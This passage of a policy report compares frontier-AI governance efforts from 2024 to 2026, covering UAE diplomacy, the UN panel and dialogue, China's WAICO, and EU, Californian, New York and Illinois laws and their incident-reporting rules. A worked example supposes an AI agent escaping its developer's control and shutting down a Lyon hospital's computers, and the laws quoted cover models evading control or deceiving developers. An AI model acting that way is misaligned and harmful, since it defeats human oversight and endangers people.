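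The state news agency WAM left the judiciary out of its own report, which appears in Aletihad's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates* (2026). According to that report, the minister called for a shift from regulation to "governance of impact and outcomes", and from individual AI models to wider systems that join governments, important industries and society. He was attending on behalf of the UAE's president, so this is probably the message the government most wanted to convey. He also met the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and reaffirmed the UAE's support for a global framework for cooperation under the UN.

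This approach differs from both the nuclear-style oversight proposed in 2023 and the pre-release tests that the signatories of the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models want. Judging AI by its outcomes suits applications such as hiring or medical diagnosis, where officials can observe mistakes and correct them. It suits rare and severe dangers much less well. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a government would want to know before the public could use the model.

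At the same meeting, Qatar's communications minister announced a Global Alliance for AI Ethics, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Qatar Launches Global Alliance for AI Ethics at UN AI Governance Dialogue* reports. The UAE had been calling for joint action for three years but announced no alliance of its own.

In October 2026 Al Olama said that the major powers must reach a consensus on regulating AI in destructive systems, and warned that the world needs a united strategy (Christou, 2026, *'Minimise catastrophes'*). As in 2023, only the strongest countries could deliver what the minister was asking for. Smaller states could agree among themselves not to buy or build certain weapons, but this would do little to restrain the largest armed forces.

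### A paper by the UAE's representative to ICAO

Mohammed Salem, the UAE's alternate representative to ICAO, proposed a more institutional idea in a research paper he presented in July 2026. He was speaking in Lisbon at the annual meeting of the Academic Council on the United Nations System, an association of scholars and practitioners who study the UN. Al Jundi, an Emirati military magazine, summarises the paper in *UAE Strengthens International Role in AI Governance at UN Conference* (2026). Salem proposes that international organisations use advanced technological expertise while states keep the authority to decide. Al Jundi likens this to the principles that have long guided civil aviation, where ICAO leaves lawmaking and enforcement to governments.

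The paper does not appear to represent official government policy. Al Jundi presents it as part of the UAE's international role and finds it consistent with the country's commitments, but describes it as research and does not attribute the framework to the cabinet or the foreign ministry.

Governments could accept Salem's division of labour fairly easily, because none would give up a power it now has. For the same reason, the arrangement would not provide the rigour that Al Olama asked for in 2023. Nuclear inspectors are useful largely because a government that has accepted safeguards cannot lawfully decide for itself what the inspectors may check.

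### American chips and Chinese ties

The UAE's interests help explain why its proposals have stayed general. Jawaher Almheiri, its commercial attaché in Washington, wrote in July 2026 that the country was "all in on the United States" when it came to AI. *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026) describes a five-gigawatt AI campus that the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with American firms. The first tenth of that capacity was due to start running in 2026. Advanced American chips began to arrive in May. The UAE has also invested in the frontier developers Anthropic and xAI.

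The US government decides how many of these chips the UAE can buy, and the UAE has accepted a form of monitoring in exchange for access. Almheiri writes that a G42 system gives American partners "continuous, verifiable visibility" over the American chips installed in the UAE. This resembles the chip register that Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023, except that the information goes to partners in one country instead of to an international body. The arrangement is some evidence that a government will tolerate close foreign oversight of its data centres in return for scarce hardware. An international AI organisation could offer chips only if the countries that control the supply took part.

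The UAE has also maintained relations with China. It joined BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, on 1 January 2024, according to Fudan University. In November 2026 the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs still described the country's relationship with China as a "comprehensive strategic partnership". Atlantic Council's *The new playbook for AI leadership* (2026) concludes that balancing between the two powers has given the UAE more options but also created uncertainty about its supply chains and about political trust.

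Al Olama's appeal for wide access also fits these interests. The UAE aims to run half of federal government operations on AI agents within two years, and it depends on foreign companies for much of the technology. It would suffer badly if a few countries kept the best models or chips to themselves. If governments decided to spread AI infrastructure around the world, the UAE's money and large data centres would put it in a good position to supply some of it. These interests don't make the appeal insincere, since many poorer countries also want wide access.

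### What the UAE has signed

The UAE's record of signing shows its position more clearly than its speeches do. The table covers the main international texts of 2026.

| Text | Subject | The UAE's position |
|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration, February | Sharing the benefits of AI | Endorsed |
| WAICO agreement, July | A new AI organisation in Shanghai | Not among the countries that signed in July |
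| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | Mandatory testing and stronger oversight | Not known to have signed |
| Paris call for AI safety and security, November | Shared evaluation and risk management | Not known to have signed |
| San Francisco Declaration, November | Protecting AI supply chains | Signed |

The New Delhi Declaration was the least demanding choice. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reports that 86 countries had endorsed it by 21 February, including the United States and China.

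The UAE's absence from WAICO is more telling, because its neighbour Oman was a founder. The Asset's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* names Oman among the signatories, but not the UAE. The UAE was also not among the eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, that signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). A Chinese report from Abu Dhabi, People's Daily's *World AI Cooperation Organization Strengthens Governance and Innovation* (2026), quotes academics at Emirati universities who welcomed the new body, but no Emirati official.

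In January 2026 the UAE instead joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply of chips, energy and other inputs for AI. On 15 November it signed the group's San Francisco Declaration with the United States and eight other countries. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and plans for five working groups. One would deal with security and resilience, and another with "pro-innovation policy frameworks". The declaration is mainly about keeping technology away from hostile buyers and thieves, and would not require anyone to test a frontier model before release.

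### Whether the UAE could mediate

Few countries have working relations with as many of the governments an AI agreement would need as the UAE does. It belongs to both BRICS and Pax Silica, and the Atlantic Council credits it with connecting advanced economies to the Global South. It can afford to fund a secretariat, and it already hosts one intergovernmental body, the International Renewable Energy Agency. It also completed the action plan that took it off FATF's grey list in 2024, so Emirati diplomats could tell other governments from experience what a demanding outside review requires.

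The UAE's dependence on the United States weakens this case considerably. A mediator has to be able to displease either side, and the United States could slow the delivery of chips that the Abu Dhabi campus relies on. Since November, China has also had reason to doubt the UAE's neutrality. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of "building an exclusive small circle" in the name of security. The UAE's stakes in Anthropic and xAI are another difficulty, because strict rules on frontier models could reduce the value of those stakes. Other possible leaders also have commercial interests in AI, but as an investor in the companies concerned, the UAE would have to declare its holdings and perhaps leave some decisions to others.

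The UAE's domestic record matters most for its more ambitious ideas. The Atlantic Council finds that the country needs stronger ethical safeguards and that its regulation is not yet fully coherent. A more serious objection is that the state punishes dissent. In 2018 an Emirati court sentenced the human-rights activist Ahmed Mansoor to ten years in prison over his social media posts. Critics could fairly ask why other countries should accept such a state's guidance on an independent AI judiciary, or on checkpoints that let governments control AI tools.

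These objections would matter much more if the UAE wanted to set standards or judge whether others had met them than if it only provided a venue and money for talks. For now, the UAE's ties to Washington probably make it more useful for bringing Gulf and developing countries into an agreement than for settling differences between the United States and China.

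## 2024 to 2026: national rules for advanced AI grow apart

While governments discussed joint action, legislators wrote their own rules. China had regulated public chatbots since 2023. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, California passed a law on frontier models in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. A company that offers one model worldwide now has to give several governments different documents by different dates.

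Common standards are meant to let several countries use the same test or incident report, and to let regulators compare findings. In the International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI*, Robert Dickens, a lawyer at White & Case, sees "very substantial inconsistencies" between the new AI laws, though he thinks some core principles are starting to emerge. The rules for frontier models fit both observations, since three American states share most of their wording while China regulates something quite different.

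### The European Union

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. The duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

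In July 2025, independent experts finished a voluntary code of practice that sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter test for four risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They normally have to use outside evaluators as well as their own staff, and they report the results to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

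### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have extra duties in Europe but none under SB 53.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction,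 carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025. An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 brought it closer to California's law, SB 53, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act uses California's thresholds and most of its definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that New York's law covers only models that companies develop or operate at least partly in the state, while California's legislators framed SB 53 to reach beyond their borders.

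New York is preparing to enforce the law. It has opened registration for large developers, and Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois requires the most outside checking. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company and can read documents that the public sees only in redacted form. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law and assesses its internal controls, but does not certify that the model is safe. A company with a weak framework could therefore probably pass if it followed that framework.

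In all three states, each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. None of the states requires a particular test or sets a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model.

### The federal government

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licence. The same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that these interventions amount to licensing in practice.

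The White House added a set of voluntary commitments, the Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight.

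Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that President Trump also signed an order in December 2025 that aimed to override state AI laws. A presidential order cannot repeal state laws, so they will continue to set the main legal duties for frontier developers in the United States unless Congress displaces them by law or a court strikes them down.

### China and Canada

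China's main rules apply to generative AI services for the public in mainland China, regardless of how much computing power was used to train the model. Under the 2023 interim measures, a service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees both steps. Providers should also test at least 1,000 sample answers and reach a pass rate of 90%, according to a 2024 technical document. The tests mainly cover political content, discrimination, privacy and accuracy. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control and weapons, but it is not binding.

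Canada has no comprehensive AI law. The government's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Canada has an AI safety institute and a voluntary code for generative AI, and its general privacy law applies to AI companies. No federal statute requires testing of frontier models.

The table compares the rules on four points.

| Jurisdiction | Models covered | Required tests | Who checks | Reporting serious incidents |
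|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Tests for systemic risks | AI Office; outside evaluators under the code | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| California | Above 10²⁶ operations | Developer's own choice | Emergency office, Attorney General | 15 days |
| New York (from January 2027) | Above 10²⁶, if developed or used partly in the state | Developer's own choice | Financial services department, Attorney General | 72 hours |
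| Illinois (in stages from January 2027) | Above 10²⁶ operations | Developer's own choice | Emergency agency, Attorney General; auditors from 2028 | 72 hours |
| US federal government | Leading models, by voluntary arrangement | Government access before release | Federal agencies; auditors the companies hire | No general AI duty |
| China | Generative AI services for the public | Content and security tests | Cyberspace Administration | 1 to 4 hours for many serious cybersecurity incidents |
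| Canada | No specific category | None specific to frontier models | No dedicated regulator | No general AI duty |

### Reporting one incident

Suppose an American company with billions of dollars in revenue has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations and sells access to it in Europe and across the United States. The company has signed the European code. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its staff learn that an agent running on the model has escaped their control and shut down the computers of a hospital in Lyon, causing a patient's death. The company would have to make the following reports.

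| Authority | Why the incident counts | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Police or another suitable public safety authority | Imminent risk of death or serious injury, if the agent is still active | Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. |
| EU AI Office and, where appropriate, French authorities | Disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious cybersecurity breach, or a death | 3 March if the disruption is serious and irreversible, 6 March for a serious breach, otherwise 11 March |
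| New York's financial services department | Loss of control that causes death or injury | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General | Loss of control that causes death or injury | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Loss of control that causes death or injury | Tuesday 16 March |

The state laws impose the 24-hour duty but do not name one authority for every case, so a single urgent warning might satisfy all three. California's office could still receive its own report twelve days after New York's, although both states define the incident in the same words.

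The state definitions cover harm wherever it happens, so the company would have to report a death in France to officials in three American states because it develops or offers the model there. It would not have to report to Canada or China under an AI law if it offered no service there and the incident did not affect them. If the agent had attacked a Chinese hospital, China's cybersecurity rules would put the duty to report mainly on the hospital, as the network's operator.

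The deadlines also start at different points. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident. New York and Illinois count from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and New York also mentions a formal determination. A company that investigated for ten days might argue that it "discovered" the incident only at the end, and report to California on day 25, but that argument would be much harder to make in Illinois.

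Even the start date of Illinois's 72-hour incident-reporting rule is open to dispute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that begin in January 2028. The Act sets that date for the framework and the audit, but its section on incidents sets no later start date, so the rule seems to apply from the start of 2027.

### How much duplication costs

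When national rules differ, companies have to pay for lawyers, documentation and sometimes separate tests for each additional set of rules. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* argues that companies may also have to build different versions of a model, and that the extra cost falls hardest on small firms. It gives no measured figure for that cost.

*Regulatory Divergence* (2018), by the International Federation of Accountants and the business group Business at OECD, surveyed more than 250 compliance leaders at financial institutions. They estimated that inconsistent rules cost 5% to 10% of annual turnover. The respondents had an interest in giving a high figure, and banks face far more rules than AI developers do, so AI companies probably lose a much smaller share.

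The argument about small firms also applies only weakly to these laws. The $500 million threshold exempts smaller developers from the frameworks and audits, though those with frontier models must still publish basic information and report incidents. The states have kept much of the paperwork compatible. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that California and New York use the same computing and revenue thresholds. All three states let a developer put the required information in a longer document, such as the system card that companies already publish with a new model, so one well-written card could meet most of the requirements.

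Large developers must still meet some requirements separately in each state. New York and Illinois each charge them a share of the cost of running the scheme, and both require ownership details, which must be renewed every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. The charges are small for a company that spends billions on computing. Staff time may matter more after an incident, when the engineers who have to stop the model are also the people who can explain to five or six authorities what happened.

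### Incidents that no state has to hear about

Gaps are easier to demonstrate than costs, because they follow from the wording of the laws. If thieves copied the model's weights but nobody was hurt, the company would have no duty to report the theft as a critical safety incident in any of the three states, because their definitions include such a theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The European code treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach with a five-day reporting deadline, so the AI Office could learn of a theft from a Californian company before California's authorities did.

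A cyberattack can also fall outside the state rules. An attack by an agent that caused $200 million of damage and no injuries would be well below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk. It would count only if it fitted another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. Europe's definition includes serious harm to property and sets no minimum amount of damage.

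The laws also leave a gap for smaller developers. In all three states, a company with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents involving its frontier model but faces no fine for failing to do so, however capable the model is. The states' fixed computing threshold will also miss a growing number of dangerous models as training requires less computing power.

Regulators may also fail to learn from each other. All three states keep incident reports out of public records, partly because details of a weakness could help an attacker. California allows its officials to pass reports to the federal government, the governor, legislators and "appropriate state agencies", but does not mention foreign governments. New York's wording, "other governmental entities", is broader. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes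 that states exchange the reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help Illinois and California, but countries such as Canada or Kenya would still need their own agreements with the states or with Washington.

These examples show that gaps exist, but not how often a serious event falls into one. Nobody can calculate that until regulators have collected several years of reports, and even then the reports will not include the events that fell into the gaps.

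### Whether governments compete to be lenient

In theory, a government could attract AI companies by offering weaker rules, and other governments might then weaken theirs to compete. This is more plausible for AI than for restaurants, because a developer can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another.

New York's experience is partly consistent with this worry. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law lowered the maximum to $1 million and dropped the ban. But the amendment also brought New York's law closer to California's, as supporters of common standards want. The change alone doesn't show whether legislators were trying to keep companies in the state or to align the two laws.

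The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, went further in the companies' favour. It would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published safety documents. That year Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which kept New York's 72-hour deadline and added audits that neither of the other states requires. Across the three states, reporting and checking requirements have become stricter over time.

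International pressure is harder to measure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, as part of a plan to make European companies more competitive. The proposal left the main duties on frontier developers in place. This is some evidence that governments soften rules to help industry, but no study has measured how much they do so in response to weaker rules abroad.

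Strong rules can also spread. A company that has already written a framework for California gains little by not applying it to customers in Texas. Axios describes New York and California as setting de facto rules for frontier companies across the United States. The effect is weaker in small markets, because companies would find it easier to withdraw a model from a small country than from California. Small countries therefore have the most to gain from acting as a group.

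### The case for different rules

Differences between laws can help regulators find out what works. California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour deadlines for reporting incidents make a fairly good experiment, because both states define an incident the same way. A short deadline may give officials time to prevent further harm, or it may lead companies to file hurried reports that they have to correct later. Illinois's audits could show whether independent auditors find problems that companies miss in their own assessments.

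It will take time to learn which reporting deadline works best. California must publish yearly summaries of incidents from January 2027 and New York from January 2028, while Illinois must publish its first by January 2029. The summaries will combine incidents and remove names, so researchers may not be able to tell whether an early report made any difference. Serious incidents may also be too rare for a fair comparison of the deadlines.

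The history of computing thresholds is a better argument against settling everything early. Trager and colleagues used 10²⁴ operations as an example in 2023, the European Union adopted 10²⁵ and the states chose 10²⁶. If governments had written the first number into a treaty, regulators might now be spending much of their time on models far behind the frontier. Even the highest number could soon be too high if governments fixed it today. To keep its definitions current, California will have its technology department review them every year from 2027, taking international standards into account.

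Brookings accepts that countries have legitimate differences in legal tradition and priorities, and does not want complete harmonisation. Governments could agree on the parts that gain most from being identical, such as the form for reporting an incident, and leave fines and liability to national law. New York could still require the form sooner than California. A common definition of an incident, with a set date for reviewing the definition, would be more useful than a permanent threshold.

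The states have built a limited version of this into their laws. A developer can meet California's or New York's reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has recognised as at least as strict as its own. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would also expect the federal rule to include independent audits. Even a federal guidance document could qualify, but the state would first have to see what it requires. The Information reported in early November 2026 that the Trump administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework.

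None of these clauses recognises a foreign rule, so a report to the AI Office in Brussels does not replace one to Sacramento. Under the unsuccessful approach in Illinois's February bill, however, a developer could have complied by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements. Mutual recognition between countries would need a similar clause.

### When the wording matches but the tests do not

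Even identical laws can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. All three states refer to "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon, but none specifies how to measure it. One developer might give its model a written virology exam. Another might ask untrained volunteers to plan a laboratory procedure with the model's help and compare them with volunteers who had only a search engine. A model could do well on the exam yet give novices little practical help, or the reverse.

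Two evaluators can also test the same model honestly and reach opposite conclusions because one made more attempts. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of independent attempts. An evaluator who tries once will probably see it fail and report that it can't do the task. One who tries 50 times has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of seeing at least one success, and would probably report that it can.

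Evaluators also have to decide whether to switch off the safety filters, which tools the model may use and how long it may work. A test with the filters on measures what an ordinary customer could do, while a test with them off comes closer to measuring what someone who stole the model's weights could do. Each test is reasonable for its purpose, but a regulator who directly compared one model's result with filters on to another's with filters off could rank the safer model as more dangerous.

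A common standard for frontier models would therefore have to include a test protocol as well as a legal definition. The protocol would set the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts, the filter settings and the result that counts as a failure. The Paris call of November 2026 addresses part of this problem with its plans for shared evaluation. Governments would also need to update the protocol as models improved, which is easier in a technical annex than in a statute that each country's legislature has to amend.

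## 2025 to July 2026: a UN forum, a Chinese-led organisation and a call for a US-led coalition

By July 2026, governments that wanted to negotiate a common test for frontier models had three possible routes. The United Nations had opened a forum to all its members, China had founded an organisation in Shanghai, and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had asked the G7, a group of large advanced economies, for a US-led coalition.

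### The UN's panel and dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 political agreement, UN members promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy meeting. The General Assembly created both by resolution on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects. They report each year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy and look for consensus.

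Rich and poor countries both supported the resolution. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Iraq spoke for the G77 and China, a large group of developing countries, and asked for fair access to AI and a full part in shaping its governance. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, valued the chance to pool knowledge and help countries build their own expertise.

The panel's members come from all five UN regions, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. They chose not to make policy recommendations in the first report, because they thought advice would politicise the panel's evidence.

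The mandates leave out most of what was proposed in 2023. Neither body can set binding standards, test models or inspect data centres, and governments do not have to act on the panel's findings. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

The dialogue is supposed to discuss the panel's reports, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Unless the Assembly extends the dialogue, the panel, which has a three-year term, will outlast it.

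### What the first Geneva session produced

The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to bring all 193 UN member states together with companies, researchers and civil society. At the meeting, the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, asked for an independent judiciary. The four main debates covered the opportunities and effects of AI, unequal access to it, safety, and human rights and oversight.

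The panel's preliminary report was the most substantial result. It estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. The panel also links sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, to severe mental-health harm.

The report's findings on AI agents cast doubt on whether annual reports are frequent enough. The length of software tasks that agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control agents lag behind. At that rate, agents could complete tasks three to eight times as long by the next report. The panel warns that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. It plans shorter briefs between reports, but the first will cover the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments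 work.

At the session, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a child safety pledge, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. Governments would still have to adopt these proposals.

The consultations before the meeting help explain why a UN agreement on frontier models would be difficult. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning the training, equipment and institutions that let a country use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. A proposal for strict testing would therefore need the support of many governments that are more worried about being left without the technology than about its safety.

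The United States sent a working-level delegation. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Roberto Viola of the European Commission asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

At a private discussion later in July, which Tanner and colleagues summarise, several participants saw the session as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance. Others found the debate abstract and could not see what would follow, given the coming change of leadership at the UN and the rivalry between the major powers. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence.

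### From Li Qiang's proposal to the Shanghai signing

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, a month before the UN resolution. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presents the plan as support for multilateralism and an answer to the Global South's call to close the digital divide.

President Xi Jinping repeated the proposal on 1 November 2025 at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. The United States skipped the leaders' part of that meeting, making it easier for Xi to present China as the champion of cooperation. In June 2026, Chinese officials said preparations were speeding up and all countries were welcome, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

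No country had formally announced that it would join until 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries. China is the remaining signatory. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China and that Guterres attended the ceremony.

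Eight more countries signed at the end of July. Fudan University names them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November China counted 38 founding members, so at least one more had joined.

The United States, Canada, Britain and every member of the European Union were among the countries that did not join WAICO in July. It therefore began with only one of the two leading AI powers, China, and none of the Western governments that have passed laws on frontier models.

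### What the founding agreement provides

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation. It is based in Shanghai and follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its task is to promote international cooperation and governance, and to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair.

The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), an organisation of mostly post-Soviet states, gives more detail on the work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists three main functions:

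- harmonising technical standards;
- making AI systems from different countries work together;
- supporting open-source AI, which developers publish for others to use and change.

The Chinese ministry's summary does not cover voting, funding or how many ratifications the agreement needs to enter into force. These terms will largely determine how independent WAICO can be of China, its host. If members decide by consensus, China could not impose a standard, but any other member could block one. If they decide by majority, China would need to persuade smaller countries, many of which want its technology. China could also gain influence by paying most of the budget.

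The agreement binds only countries that ratify it or accept it in an equivalent way. China was the first to do so, when its national legislature's standing committee approved the agreement on 6 November 2026 in a decision that Beijing Daily published. Russia's government followed by 18 November, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. The government ordered its foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined.

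China and Russia are the only two of the 38 founders known to have completed this step. On 9 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still described WAICO's practical operation as yet to come, the business newspaper Yicai reported.

### Why WAICO is mainly about sharing technology

The Russian parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta gives WAICO's aims as more cooperation, wider access to AI technology and services, and the promotion of safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. But none of the three functions that RCC lists is a safety check.

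Some technical standards specify how systems exchange data, so that a Kazakh hospital could connect a Chinese diagnostic model to its own records. Others specify what a developer must test before releasing a model and what result counts as a failure. WAICO could eventually write both kinds, but its published functions suggest the first. Nothing China has announced would require a member to test a frontier model or withhold a dangerous one.

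Guo's stated priorities support this reading. He said the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, so that all countries could share in the benefits of AI. These priorities closely match what governments ranked first in the UN consultations, which probably helps explain how China gathered 38 founders within four months.

Around the time of the signing, Xi also promised 5,000 AI research projects, training programmes and cooperation centres, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. These are China's own commitments, and it could carry them out without WAICO.

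China has valuable models to share. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East writes that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matches the best American models. However, Britain's AI Security Institute found two other Chinese open models some months behind on cyber tasks. China would find it harder to supply hardware, since it has only about a fifth as much large-scale AI computing power as the United States.

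WAICO partly resembles the Frontier AI Collaborative that Lewis Ho and his co-authors proposed in 2023, but China has not announced that members must accept stricter rules in return for access. Open models also make dangerous uses more likely to spread along with useful ones, because nobody can recall a model once it is released.

Chinese institutions are working on evaluation outside WAICO. At a UN technology summit in Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their test resources and benchmarks. WAICO could become more useful for safety if its members chose to take up that work.

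### The companies' proposal at Évian

The third route began on 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian, France, when about a dozen technology executives had a closed lunch with the leaders, including President Trump. There, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* bases its account mainly on anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC, so the details are less certain than those of a published plan.

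Amodei reportedly suggested that countries arrange structured access to frontier models and trade chips and other critical components among themselves, excluding China. They would also work together on the dangers of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence.

Sam Altman of OpenAI separately proposed an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give countries a place to cooperate. This is much more modest than the IAEA-style authority that OpenAI's leaders described in 2023. The published wording of his proposal does not exclude China, and standards could hardly be globally accepted without it.

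The lunch ended without commitments, but the leaders adopted nine declarations at the summit, including one on protecting children online. They also discussed supply chains, AI infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Their texts did not mention the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, although ministers had updated its reporting system in May.

#### How Canada, France and the United States responded

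Canada gave the most favourable reported answer. Two of CNBC's sources said that Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. His office did not immediately comment. Agreeing that the United States could lead does not commit Canada to joining, and in September Canada proposed an international body of its own.

France, the host, also brought executives from Mistral (France), Cohere (Canada), Sakana AI (Japan) and Sarvam AI (India) to the summit, and included Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea in the discussions. The Next Web interprets the guest list as an effort to make the conversation global and less purely American. It reports no direct French reply to Amodei and Hassabis, but notes that France and the EU have taken their own approaches to regulation, which do not assume American leadership.

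Trump brought his treasury, commerce and state secretaries to the lunch, but the administration made no public commitment there to lead the coalition. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the other leaders acknowledged that the United States could take the main role in setting standards. This is a company's account of foreign governments' views, and OpenAI would benefit if the rules came from its home country.

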